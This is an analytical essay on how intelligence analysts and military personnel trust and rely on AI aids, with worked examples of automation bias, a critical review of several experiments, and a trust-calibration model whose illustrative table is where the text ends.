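# Human-machine decision-making in intelligence analysis: trust, teamwork and error correction

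## Intelligence analysis, machine aids and the research on their use

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgements that a government or a military commander can use. Software now translates foreign-language reports, finds aircraft in satellite images and drafts text, and an analyst must decide how much of the output to believe. Research on human-machine decision-making studies when people accept a machine's advice, whether they notice when it is wrong, and how best to split a judgement between person and machine.

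### From a question to an assessment

Intelligence work starts with something a decision-maker needs to know but cannot find out in person. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers rely on a service to collect and interpret information they cannot reach themselves. Martin gives the example of a military planner who cannot go and look at an enemy's missile systems.

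Suppose a defence minister wants to know whether a neighbouring state has moved bombers to an airfield near the border. Agencies model what happens next in slightly different ways. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, combine several of their versions into six stages:

1. Direction: the minister's question becomes a priority for the service.
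2. Collection: the service plans which satellites, intercepts, human sources and partner agencies might answer it.
3. Processing and exploitation: staff and software extract information from the raw material, for instance by labelling images.
4. Analysis: the analyst judges whether this material bears on the question, joins it to other material and looks for a pattern.
5. Dissemination: the service marks the finished intelligence by urgency and threat and sends it out.
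6. Feedback: the minister responds, and the response changes the direction.

Blanchard and Taddeo also distinguish between data, information and intelligence. The pixels of the satellite image are data. "A large aircraft stood on the northern apron on Tuesday morning" is information. "The neighbour has probably moved a bomber unit forward" is intelligence, because it combines several pieces of information to support a decision. Information can become data again, as when an analyst feeds the sentence about the aircraft to another program.

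US law requires finished intelligence assessments to be timely, objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. Congress drew these requirements from the findings of the commissions on the September 11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction (Belfer Center, 2024). Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets them out in five analytic standards and nine standards of "tradecraft", the profession's word for its methods.

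Even a product that meets these standards can omit much of the analysis behind it. According to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the document that reaches the reader usually leaves out the alternative hypotheses the analyst considered and the biases she weighed in her sources. A minister who reads that bombers have arrived may also never learn whether a person or a program first identified the aircraft.

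### Where machines enter the work

Language processing is the oldest use described here. Fortune (2024) reported that, before generative AI, the CIA already used software for translation and for alerting analysts outside working hours. Because the events were secret, analysts learned from an alert only that something needed their attention. Blanchard and Taddeo cite a conversational search program from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that saves criminal intelligence analysts from repeating the same queries. Language models can also summarise long texts, which reduces analysts' reading time.

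Object identification is the best publicly documented use of machine aids, mostly because the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, discusses it in public. Its main system is Maven, a 2017 Pentagon project whose imagery side moved to NGA in January 2023. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Maven detects and identifies objects in images and video within military analysts' ordinary workflows. MeriTalk (2025) reported a $28 million contract with the software company Palantir to bring a related product, the Maven Smart System, to more NGA analysts. Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*, describes another contract, under which the satellite company Maxar supplies machine detections that classify aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars.

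Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, described the order of work in June 2026 in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. Computer vision runs on the image first and helps the analyst know which images to open, and the analyst then works out what the objects mean. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives a matching account, in which the software flags objects and analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels. The analyst therefore usually sees the machine's answer before forming her own.

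Some intelligence products involve no analyst. NGA director Frank Whitworth said in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* that the agency circulates some products under the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label includes a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image or only handled the distribution, which helps the minister tell whether a person or a machine identified the aircraft as a bomber.

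Weighing hypotheses and estimating probabilities are harder to document. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" for the agency's analytic platforms. *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (Government Executive, 2026) reported that these tools will help draft key judgements, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends. Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Drafting and thinking may be hard to separate in practice, because drafting "we assess that these aircraft are bombers" involves choosing one hypothesis over others.

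Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Government Executive reported only that AI generated the report, whereas Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* describe it as produced with no human involvement. None of the three mentions software that estimates the probability of a future event. Blanchard and Taddeo found commentators mostly pessimistic about machines predicting events such as terrorist attacks below the level of whole populations, though their review dates from early 2023 and discusses language models of the GPT-3 generation. Agencies may already use machine probability estimates of the kind studied in experiments, or may be planning to, but it is unclear from the public record which is true.

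The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, is drafting a common policy framework and standards to speed up their adoption of AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

### Why trust is hard to get right here

Intelligence analysts, unlike radiologists, have to deal with adversaries who try to mislead them. A state that expects satellites overhead has reason to park a plywood bomber in the open and keep the real one under a roof. Software trained on pictures of real aircraft may label the decoy as a bomber with high confidence, and an analyst could not foresee this error from the software's good record on images without decoys. Human sources can also lie, and a program that summarises their reports will repeat the lies in fluent prose.

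It is also hard to find out who was right. A weather forecaster knows by the next evening whether it rained, but an analyst may not learn for years whether the aircraft was a bomber, if she ever does. The "feedback" in the sixth stage of the cycle does not solve this problem, because it is the minister's response, which guides the next question and can be favourable even when the assessment is wrong.

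NGA has a feedback loop of its own: Baker described how the agency structures analysts' observations and returns them to its AI systems. This should improve the software where the analysts are right. Where an analyst has waved through a wrong label, though, the same loop could hand the error back to the model as a confirmed example. Agreement between analyst and machine would then rise without either becoming more accurate. (This is an inference from the design; Baker, as MeriTalk reported him, neither raised the problem nor described a guard against it.)

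Time is also limited, as Maxar's contract requires detections within hours of the satellite's pass. There is too much imagery for people to check all of it. Blanchard and Taddeo quote an NGA director's estimate that the agency would need eight million analysts to read by hand all the imagery it would collect over twenty years. They also cite a University of Missouri program that searched about 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites, matched human accuracy at 90% and worked eighty times faster. Whitworth named targeting, warning and the safety of navigation as work where a human may need to double-check the model, but in targeting and warning there may not be time to do so.

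### The terms, applied to one aircraft

When software draws a box around an aircraft in an image and labels it "bomber", the analyst can accept the label, check it (for example, by measuring the wingspan or finding an older image) or reject it.

*Trust* is an analyst's expectation that the software will perform well when the outcome is uncertain and matters, while *reliance* is what she does with the label. They do not always match. An analyst may tell a researcher that she has little faith in the software and still accept every box at the end of a long shift. A colleague who trusts it completely may measure each wingspan because his supervisor insists. The first analyst would appear more sceptical on a questionnaire, even though she is the one letting errors through.

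*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the machine is on the task and case at hand. The last words of that definition do a lot of work, as some invented figures show. Let the software scan 10,000 parked aircraft, of which 10 are bombers. It finds 9 of the 10, and it wrongly labels 1% of the other 9,990 as bombers, which makes about 100 false alarms:

$$P(\text{bomber} \mid \text{label "bomber"}) \approx \frac{9}{9 + 100} \approx 8\%$$

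The software has classified about 99% of all the aircraft correctly, and a seller could truthfully advertise that number. But the label in front of the analyst has about an 8% chance of being right, and her trust in it is calibrated if her confidence is close to that figure. At an airfield known to host bombers, the same label would deserve far more trust.

*Automation bias* is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Forwarding all 109 "bomber" labels to the minister unchecked would be a clear case. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is good enough to use. In an example with different figures, the software identifies 95 of every 100 aircraft correctly and the analyst, working alone, identifies 85. She has ignored the software since she saw it mistake a transport for a bomber, so she makes 15 mistakes per 100 aircraft instead of the 5 she would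 make by following it.

An analyst who sensibly follows software that is right 95% of the time will still pass on some wrong labels, so one accepted error does not prove automation bias. To test for that bias, a researcher has to look across many cases and compare the analyst's results with those the analyst could have achieved by checking more labels or different ones.

Relying on the machine can lead to two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a wrong output, such as when the software labels a transport aircraft a bomber and the analyst reports a bomber. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, such as when the software doesn't mark a real bomber under netting and the analyst moves on. Omission errors are much harder to find afterward because there is no wrong label on the screen to question. When software also chooses which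 images the analyst opens, the missed bomber may be in an image that no one saw.

### Which evidence comes closest to real analysts

Three general works supply much of the theory for this subject. de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, model how trust between people and robots develops over a long working relationship. Andrews and colleagues (2022), in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, review what happens when team members understand their task and each other in similar ways, and ask how far this applies to teams that include AI. Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Human-machine Collaborative Decision-making*, describe how joint decision-making by people and machines has evolved and where it may go next.

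The work by de Visser and colleagues is a theoretical model, and the other two are reviews. None of the three is about intelligence agencies. They can help researchers choose what to test, but it would take experiments to find out whether an analyst would catch a mislabelled aircraft. Blanchard and Taddeo write about intelligence agencies but explicitly leave trust and automation bias to separate research.

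Ranked by how close the participants are to the people in question, the evidence runs as follows:

1. Experiments with working intelligence analysts on analytic tasks.
2. Experiments with military personnel, or with trained analysts outside the intelligence services, such as those in the police.
3. Experiments with other professionals who judge uncertain evidence with a machine's help, for example doctors reading scans.
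4. Experiments with students or members of the public, often on short and simplified tasks.

The ranking does not include official statements, which show that a tool exists and what its owners want from it. For instance, NGA says the objectives Maven has helped with include model accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance, but it publishes no test or error rate with the claim.

Few studies are at the top of the ranking, partly because of secrecy. Blanchard and Taddeo had to work from public information, most of it American. Agencies may have run good trials whose results outsiders cannot read.

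How well an experiment's results apply to analysts depends on its task as well as its participants. Researchers must know the right answer to count errors, but analysts at work do not have it. If the experiment also tells participants the answer after every trial, they can learn how reliable the machine is in a way analysts cannot. A student who gets no feedback and faces an occasional decoy may resemble an analyst more in this respect than an officer who gets a score after each image.

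Another weakness of the research is its short duration. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found that research on teamwork had mostly followed teams that worked together for hours, usually in one place, and that it was unclear whether models of human teams fit teams that include AI. An analyst may use the same software for years, and the software changes in that time, so a finding about how people treat a box drawn around an aircraft may not apply to a program that writes fluent paragraphs arguing that the aircraft is a bomber.

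## When people accept or reject machine advice

Researchers who study reliance usually have participants make a first judgement, see the machine's advice and then give a final answer. In the airfield example, the analyst decides whether an aircraft is a bomber or a transport before she sees the software's label, and can then keep or change her answer.

With only two possible answers, the advice gives her a reason to switch only if it contradicts her. Sometimes she is wrong and the software is right, so switching removes an error. At other times she is right and the software is wrong, so switching adds one. Her final accuracy is therefore

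$$A_{\text{final}} = A_{\text{first}} + P(\text{first wrong, advice right}) \times s_{\text{good}} - P(\text{first right, advice wrong}) \times s_{\text{bad}}$$

where $s_{\text{good}}$ is how often she switches when the advice would correct her, and $s_{\text{bad}}$ is how often she switches when it would mislead her. (The formula ignores people who drop an answer that the advice has just confirmed.)

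Suppose she is right 70% of the time on her own, the software is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The software would then correct her in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of cases and mislead her in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. If she switches in 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, she ends up slightly ahead of the software:

$$0.70 + 0.24 \times 0.60 - 0.14 \times 0.30 = 0.802$$

If she switches at rates of 50% and 30% instead, her final accuracy is 77.8%. That is better than her unaided 70%, but worse than the 80% she would have reached by accepting every label from the software.

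Switching more often cannot by itself make her more accurate than the software. If she switches at the same rate $r$ whether the advice is good or bad, her accuracy is $0.70 + 0.10r$, which reaches the software's 80% only when she always switches. To do better, she has to tell good advice from bad, which is hard because the software is right in only 63% of their disagreements (24 out of 38). Even then, the cases that both get wrong limit her accuracy. If a decoy fools them both, for example, there is no disagreement for her to resolve.

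The formula also shows why the overall switching rate, the main figure many experiments report, is a poor measure of automation bias. The analyst who reached 80.2% accuracy switched in 18.6% of all cases. A colleague who switched as often but couldn't tell good advice from bad would reach 74.9%.

### Nine thousand members of the public

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report an experiment run in 2022 on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants did not need a military or intelligence background.

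In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the problem worse.

Respondents used a guide to aircraft features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. They then did ten test rounds, the first five easier than the last five. Respondents had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and some of the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden in the image.

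After the first answer came a recommendation from a "team member". Horowitz and Kahn varied three things about it at random:

- The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task (the high-confidence label) or was still going through it (the low-confidence label).
- The recommendation was either right or wrong.

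These make eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, respondents got no recommendation and no chance to change their answer.

Across the conditions with advice, people switched 23% of the time. Harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and the high-confidence label raised it by about 1.7 points. The label made more difference for human advisers than for algorithms. People followed a well-tested human more than a well-tested algorithm, but they followed an algorithm still in testing more than a human still in training. Respondents with above-average trust in AI switched noticeably more for the well-tested algorithm than for the one still in testing, while the description of testing made little difference to those with below-average trust.

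The paper's title comes from its result on AI background, an index that combines factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it from news or acquaintances, and experience of using it or programming. Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. They predicted that complete novices would distrust the algorithm, people with a little knowledge would rely on it too much, and well-informed people would rely on it about as much as they should. The estimated probability of switching after AI advice did rise from 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top.

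The 16% figure extrapolates beyond the data. Horowitz and Kahn fitted the curve with a squared term, and their coefficients (1.289 for the index and −1.547 for its square) give 16% only at an index value of 1. No respondent scored above about 0.9, where the same coefficients give roughly 19%, much the same as for the novices. Very few respondents were near the top, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The fitted curve peaks at an index of about 0.42, while three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31. The raw averages turn down earlier, near the middle of the sample. So there is decent evidence that a little AI background goes with more switching, but much weaker evidence about experts.

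The curve also measures switching after good and bad advice combined, so it can't show on its own where aversion ends and bias begins. Horowitz and Kahn come closer in an appendix analysis of respondents who had done badly in practice, which checks whether each switch after AI advice fixed an error or created one. The share that fixed an error rose with AI background from about 50%, the rate expected from blind switching here, to nearly 70%. That supports the idea that informed people choose better when to switch. But the study didn't assign respondents their AI background, which may stand in for education, attention or general ability.

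A more basic difficulty is that respondents were bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. People who have just learned that they do no better than chance, and who read that an algorithm has been extensively tested, have good reason to take its advice. The advice was right only about half the time, but respondents weren't told this, and the test rounds gave no feedback that could have shown it. It therefore seems sensible that those with no correct practice answers switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

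Horowitz and Kahn defended using members of the public as participants by arguing that they saw no reason to expect them to differ from the low-ranking military personnel who would do such identification in practice. Three years later, they had data to test that assumption.

### West Point cadets and their civilian peers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. They emailed all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. For comparison, they used the 702 respondents from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

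The team made two competing predictions about automation bias. Officers might rely on machines more than civilians do, because fast-moving combat favors delegation and few officers understand the technology's limits. Or military training might make them more careful. West Point teaches all cadets about working with AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". In either case, the team expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion than the public.

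| | Young public (702) | Cadets (236) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| AI background (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Stated trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Switching, high-confidence label | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switching, low-confidence label | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted | 18.2% | 8.3% |
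| Coded as "algorithm aversion", share of trials counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets and the public reported almost the same trust in AI but behaved quite differently, which is a good reason to distinguish trust from reliance. Their views of AI also differed in ways the overall trust score doesn't show. Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, while the public tended to agree.

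Kahn and colleagues analysed errors only in the easy rounds with AI advice, because in the hard rounds the image hid a feature completely and participants couldn't check the advice against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. The advice was wrong about half the time, so the rates are roughly twice as high among trials with wrong advice. A regression on the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for practice score, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, estimated the rates at 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3%).

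The gap is probably real, although the cadets' figure is based on only 20 wrong switches. When the regression accounts for the same person contributing several trials, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

#### Did the cadets respond to evidence of quality?

Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had completed its testing (8.5%) as when it had not (4.6%). Members of the public switched about as often in both cases. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to either group. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as "justified confidence", meaning confidence based on evidence of how well a system performs.

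That is a fair description of the cadets' attitude, but it is less clear that the attitude helped them. In this experiment, algorithms described as fully tested gave wrong advice as often as those described as still in testing. The published rates also combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones. The same habit would help a real analyst if a description such as "extensively tested" reflected performance on her kind of image, but would hurt her if the phrase were only marketing.

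The switching rates need some caution. Kahn and colleagues discuss overall rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, about half the 14% and 23% in their tables of descriptive statistics, and do not explain the discrepancy. The relative difference between the groups is similar in both sets of figures.

The cadets' machine adviser gave them one word, "friendly" or "enemy", with a sentence about its testing. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) was wrong to describe the cadets as looking at the tool's own confidence indicators and their errors as trust in a mistaken chatbot. How people treat a machine's stated certainty about a particular case is a separate question.

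#### What the "aversion" figure counts

Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the system.

Kahn and colleagues' aversion figure seems to suggest that cadets rejected correct advice 44% of the time, which would matter a great deal if true. They concluded that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever makes cadets less prone to over-reliance does not seem to make them more willing to take good advice. Both conclusions are doubtful because of the denominators used to calculate the rates.

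Kahn and colleagues seem to have included cases in which the AI's advice agreed with the participant's first answer, although they describe filtering for contradictions. Each participant had five easy rounds, and AI advice appeared in four of the nine conditions, which makes about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice for the 702 civilians and about 524 for the 236 cadets. The reported totals are 1,592 and 516. If they included only contradictions, they should be about half as large, because advice that is right half the time contradicts anyone half the time, however skilled they are.

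The totals therefore seem to include every easy round with AI advice. If so, a cadet who correctly answered "enemy", saw the algorithm agree and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice, because she did not switch. The size of the figure also suggests this. Advice was correct in about half the trials, so 45% of all trials means that participants "rejected" about 90% of the correct advice they received. This is an inference from the arithmetic. The online appendix neither confirms it nor rules it out, because it does not report how many first answers already matched the advice.

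A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. It assumes that exactly half of the advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as practice answers. The cadets would then have received correct advice in 258 trials and already agreed with it in about 199. In the other 59 or so, the advice contradicted their first answer, and they switched 29 times, or about half the time. By the same calculation, the public switched 78 times in about 382 such trials, or about a fifth of the time. On these assumptions, the cadets were much more willing than the public to accept a correction, which Kahn and colleagues had predicted but thought they had not found.

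The exact figures are unreliable, because the same assumptions imply that civilians switched to wrong advice (35%) more often than to right advice (20%), which is hard to believe. Civilians' first answers in the test rounds were probably better than their practice answers, perhaps because they had learned from the feedback. If those first answers were right about 65% of the time, both switching rates would be about 28%, and the cadets would still seem more willing than the civilians to accept corrections.

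This problem doesn't undermine the finding on automation bias, which may even be stronger than it looks. Only people whose first answer is right can switch to a wrong one. Cadets were probably right more often at first, so they had more opportunities to make that switch, but they still made it fewer times.

#### Was it the training?

Defense One reported in a headline that cadets "can be trained" to evaluate AI better. Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests such training could be effective, but added that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military. Kahn and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

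They have good reason to be careful, because nobody randomly assigned young people to West Point or civilian life. Students chose the academy, which also selected them. The comparison group comes from nine countries, and only some of its members are American. The two surveys were also three years apart, one before and one after ChatGPT and similar tools spread. Kahn and colleagues answer that recognising aircraft shapes needs no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little since 2022. The first point is sound for the task itself, but the study measures how people treat advice from an AI, which three years of using chatbots that make things up might well change.

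Skill is the most obvious rival explanation. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians 52%, and people who can match the tail shape to the guide themselves need advice less. The regression adjusts for the practice score, but a score out of five measures skill poorly. Someone who is right 77% of the time will get three or fewer out of five about one time in three, and someone guessing will get four or more about one time in five. The adjustment therefore removes only part of the difference in skill, and the rest can look like an effect of being at West Point.

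Effort could matter too. The practice rounds had no time limit and came with a guide to the three features, so a score of 52% suggests that some civilians were clicking through. A person who clicks at random will switch from a right first answer to a wrong final one a quarter of the time, and this counts as automation bias when the advice is wrong. The public's adjusted rate of automation bias was 18%, and some of that could come from bored participants clicking at random.

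The explanation based on AI knowledge also has problems. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along the 2023 curve, past the point where a little knowledge leads to over-reliance. But the cadets' average AI background of 0.41 is almost exactly where that curve peaks, so the curve would predict frequent switching. The comparison is rough because the team changed the index's weights between the papers. In the new regression, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice.

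The practical lesson for an intelligence agency is more limited than the headline finding suggests. Cadets who were good at a simple task were seldom misled by a machine they could check. An agency could find out whether a course reduces automation bias by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its new analysts and testing everyone before the other half takes it.

Even then, the aircraft task would not detect omission errors, because participants in the control condition had no second chance to answer. Its advice is also far less accurate than that of most software in service, and people tend to check less when a machine is nearly always right. Finally, participants make a first judgement before they see the advice, whereas NGA's analysts usually see the software's answer first.

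### Which uses of AI senior officers say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges for *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). Most were between 36 and 55 years old, and the military will draw its future generals and admirals from this group.

He used a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers use to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equal adversary. The experiment randomly varied nine features of the description: the platform, the purpose, the precision, the degree of autonomy, the civilian deaths, the soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, the regulation and the other countries using the technology. Each officer read nine descriptions and rated his or her trust in the technology on a five-point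 scale after each. Because the features vary independently, averaging over many descriptions shows how much each feature affects the rating.

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. Going from the lowest level to the highest cut trust by 0.31, more than one full step on the original scale. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 over moderate precision. Compared with shared control between person and machine, full autonomy lowered officers' trust by 0.09, and manual operation also lowered it. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. The platform made no clear difference, nor did which other country had the technology, even when it was China or Russia.

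Officers trusted AI most for collecting intelligence, with an average score of 0.68. That is 0.07 higher than for strikes, or a little over a quarter of one step on the five-point scale. They were mildly favourable to both uses, as long as the other features were acceptable. When Lushenko combined strikes with full autonomy, trust fell by a further 0.12.

The survey covered collecting intelligence, which is a different job from drawing conclusions from it. An officer may be happy for an algorithm to steer a satellite but reluctant to let it interpret the images. Lushenko argues that the officers' attitudes probably carry over between battlefield use and strategic decisions. However, his scenario describes a technology used in a war, and he suggests that other researchers test strategic decisions directly.

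His measure of trust also differs from an expectation under uncertainty, because the officers rated the system after reading how many civilians had died and how much the system had contributed. A low rating for a system that kills more than a thousand civilians may express disapproval of the result rather than doubt about how the system will perform.

No officer in the survey received a recommendation or had to act on one. Predicting behaviour from such ratings is risky because, in the West Point comparison, two groups had nearly equal trust scores but one followed wrong advice twice as often as the other. Lushenko's results are a better guide to which systems senior officers would support buying or approving.

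### Israeli personnel and strike recommendations

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the newest study with military participants, asked them to make decisions. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the results online in July 2026, and Schneier (2026) reproduces the abstract in *AI for Military Support*.

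*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants decided whether to approve strikes. They were more willing to approve when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. A reader who commented on Schneier's post says the second experiment showed three points of source data with each scenario. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

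Differences between the tasks should help explain why this seems to contradict Horowitz and Kahn, who found over-reliance among people with a little AI knowledge. Misidentifying an aircraft in their survey hurts nobody, even within the story, whereas approving a strike on bad information kills people in the scenario. Earlier research had linked high stakes to reluctance to follow algorithms. Many participants may also have had training or experience that made the strike scenario vivid.

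The two studies also define aversion differently. In the Israeli experiments, it is a lower approval rate for a machine's recommendation than for a human's. This preference is a mistake only if the machine is at least as accurate as the officers it would replace. A soldier who trusts an experienced colleague more than a new targeting system may be well calibrated.

For the same reason, a comparison between sources cannot rule out automation bias. If participants had approved every recommendation from both sources without examining any, the comparison would have shown no difference, yet every wrong recommendation would have led to an approved strike. To detect automation bias, a study must include recommendations known to be wrong and count how often people approve them.

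According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion and promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the system's recommendations, but the same caution applies here. Accepting machine advice more often helps only if the increase comes mainly from cases in which the machine is right. In the formula, an explanation should raise $s_{\text{good}}$ by more than it raises $s_{\text{bad}}$, weighted by how often each situation arises. An explanation that raises both equally would persuade people without making them better judges, and would bring no gain if the machine is wrong as often as its user.

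Another reader commenting on Schneier's post pointed out the tension with press reports from Gaza that operators approved targets suggested by an Israeli system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of such hasty reviews were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, what looked like automation bias in individual operators may have been their commanders' policy. The same could happen in an intelligence agency. If a supervisor tells an analyst to forward every "bomber" label above a certain score, she is following instructions when she does so, even if she is sceptical, and the minister still receives the wrong labels along with the right ones.

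## How trust changes as people and machines work together

Experiments that measure whether people change their answers after a machine's advice cover a single session, but de Visser and colleagues designed their 2020 model for teams that last months or years. The model describes how each encounter with a machine changes what a person expects of the next one. They use "robot" to mean any artificial team member, including software without a body, but they have in mind future machines with humanlike social skills. The model therefore suits an assistant that converses with an analyst better than a program that draws boxes around aircraft in images.

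### From expectation to goodwill

Person and machine go through the same steps in the model. For an analyst and an assistant that identifies aircraft, the steps run as follows:

1. *Prediction.* Each estimates how trustworthy the other is, which covers ability, integrity and benevolence towards the team. On the first day the analyst has only the tool's reputation and her experience of similar software to go on.
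2. *Trust stance.* She weighs the risk and adopts an attitude to the tool for this task. An open stance means following its advice, and a closed one means not following it.
3. *Agreement.* They settle how to work. A formal agreement states who owes what to whom and under what condition. For instance, the tool must display a second image whenever it reports a bomber. Informal habits cover the rest.
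4. *Observation.* Each sees how the other performs. Any mismatch between stance and performance counts as a "trust violation", even a pleasant one such as a lucky guess.
5. *Revision.* The analyst adjusts her stance and may tighten or relax the agreement.

De Visser and colleagues call all this passive calibration, because it can happen without anyone trying to manage trust. In active calibration, one party tries to correct the other's view of it. The tool would need to estimate both its own reliability and how reliable the analyst thinks it is. If she trusts it too much, the tool attempts trust dampening, for example by warning of its limits or asking for help. It attempts trust repair when she trusts it too little, with an apology, an explanation or a promise to improve.

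A tool that can foresee a failure can warn the analyst, then refer back to the warning when the failure happens. If no failure follows, the warning may needlessly reduce her trust in the tool, although it may also prompt her to pay closer attention. When a failure happens without a warning, her trust needs repair, and de Visser and colleagues suspect that this is the most common case.

Each encounter adds to or subtracts from what de Visser and colleagues call *relationship equity*, an emotional resource that predicts the goodwill between two parties. The idea comes from John Gottman's research on couples, which tracked positive and negative expressions from moment to moment. Couples who consistently expressed more positives than negatives did better, and later researchers found that a similar ratio predicted how well teams performed. By analogy, a machine that has built up plenty of goodwill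 should lose little trust when it fails, while one in deficit should lose a lot over a small mistake. De Visser and colleagues also expect teams with more goodwill to need fewer formal agreements and corrections.

They describe how to calculate equity in two ways that don't match. Count each good act as $x_i = +1$ and each bad one as $x_i = -1$, and let $G_n$ be the running total after $n$ acts. According to one of the paper's ten propositions, equity rises with every positive act and falls with every negative one, as the running total does. Elsewhere in the paper, equity is the area under the graph of that total:

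$$E_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} G_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (n-i+1)\,x_i$$

The area under the running total keeps growing after a bad act as long as the total is above zero, and it gives early acts more weight. A tool that succeeds eight times out of ten ends with a running total of 6 whatever the order, but the area is 17 if both failures come first and 49 if they come last. Goodwill may work this way, since first impressions matter. If it does, people can have very different amounts of goodwill toward two tools with the same number of successes and failures.

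### Ten uses, two failures

De Visser and colleagues give no formula for trust and say their model is not ready for computational implementation, but an invented rule can show how its parts interact. In this rule, trust is the analyst's estimate of the chance that the tool's next answer is right. Her trust moves a fifth of the way towards 100% after a right answer, and a fifth of the way towards zero after a failure she knows about. The tool is right 80% of the time, but she starts at 90% because the demonstration impressed her.

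| Use | Tool's answer | She learns of both failures | Goodwill halves each fall | She never learns of the second failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | Right | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | Right | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | Wrong | 76% | 85% | 76% |
| 5 | Right | 81% | 88% | 81% |
| 6 | Right | 85% | 91% | 85% |
| 7 | Right | 88% | 93% | 88% |
| 8 | Wrong | 70% | 83% | 90% |
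| 9 | Right | 76% | 87% | 92% |
| 10 | Right | 81% | 89% | 94% |

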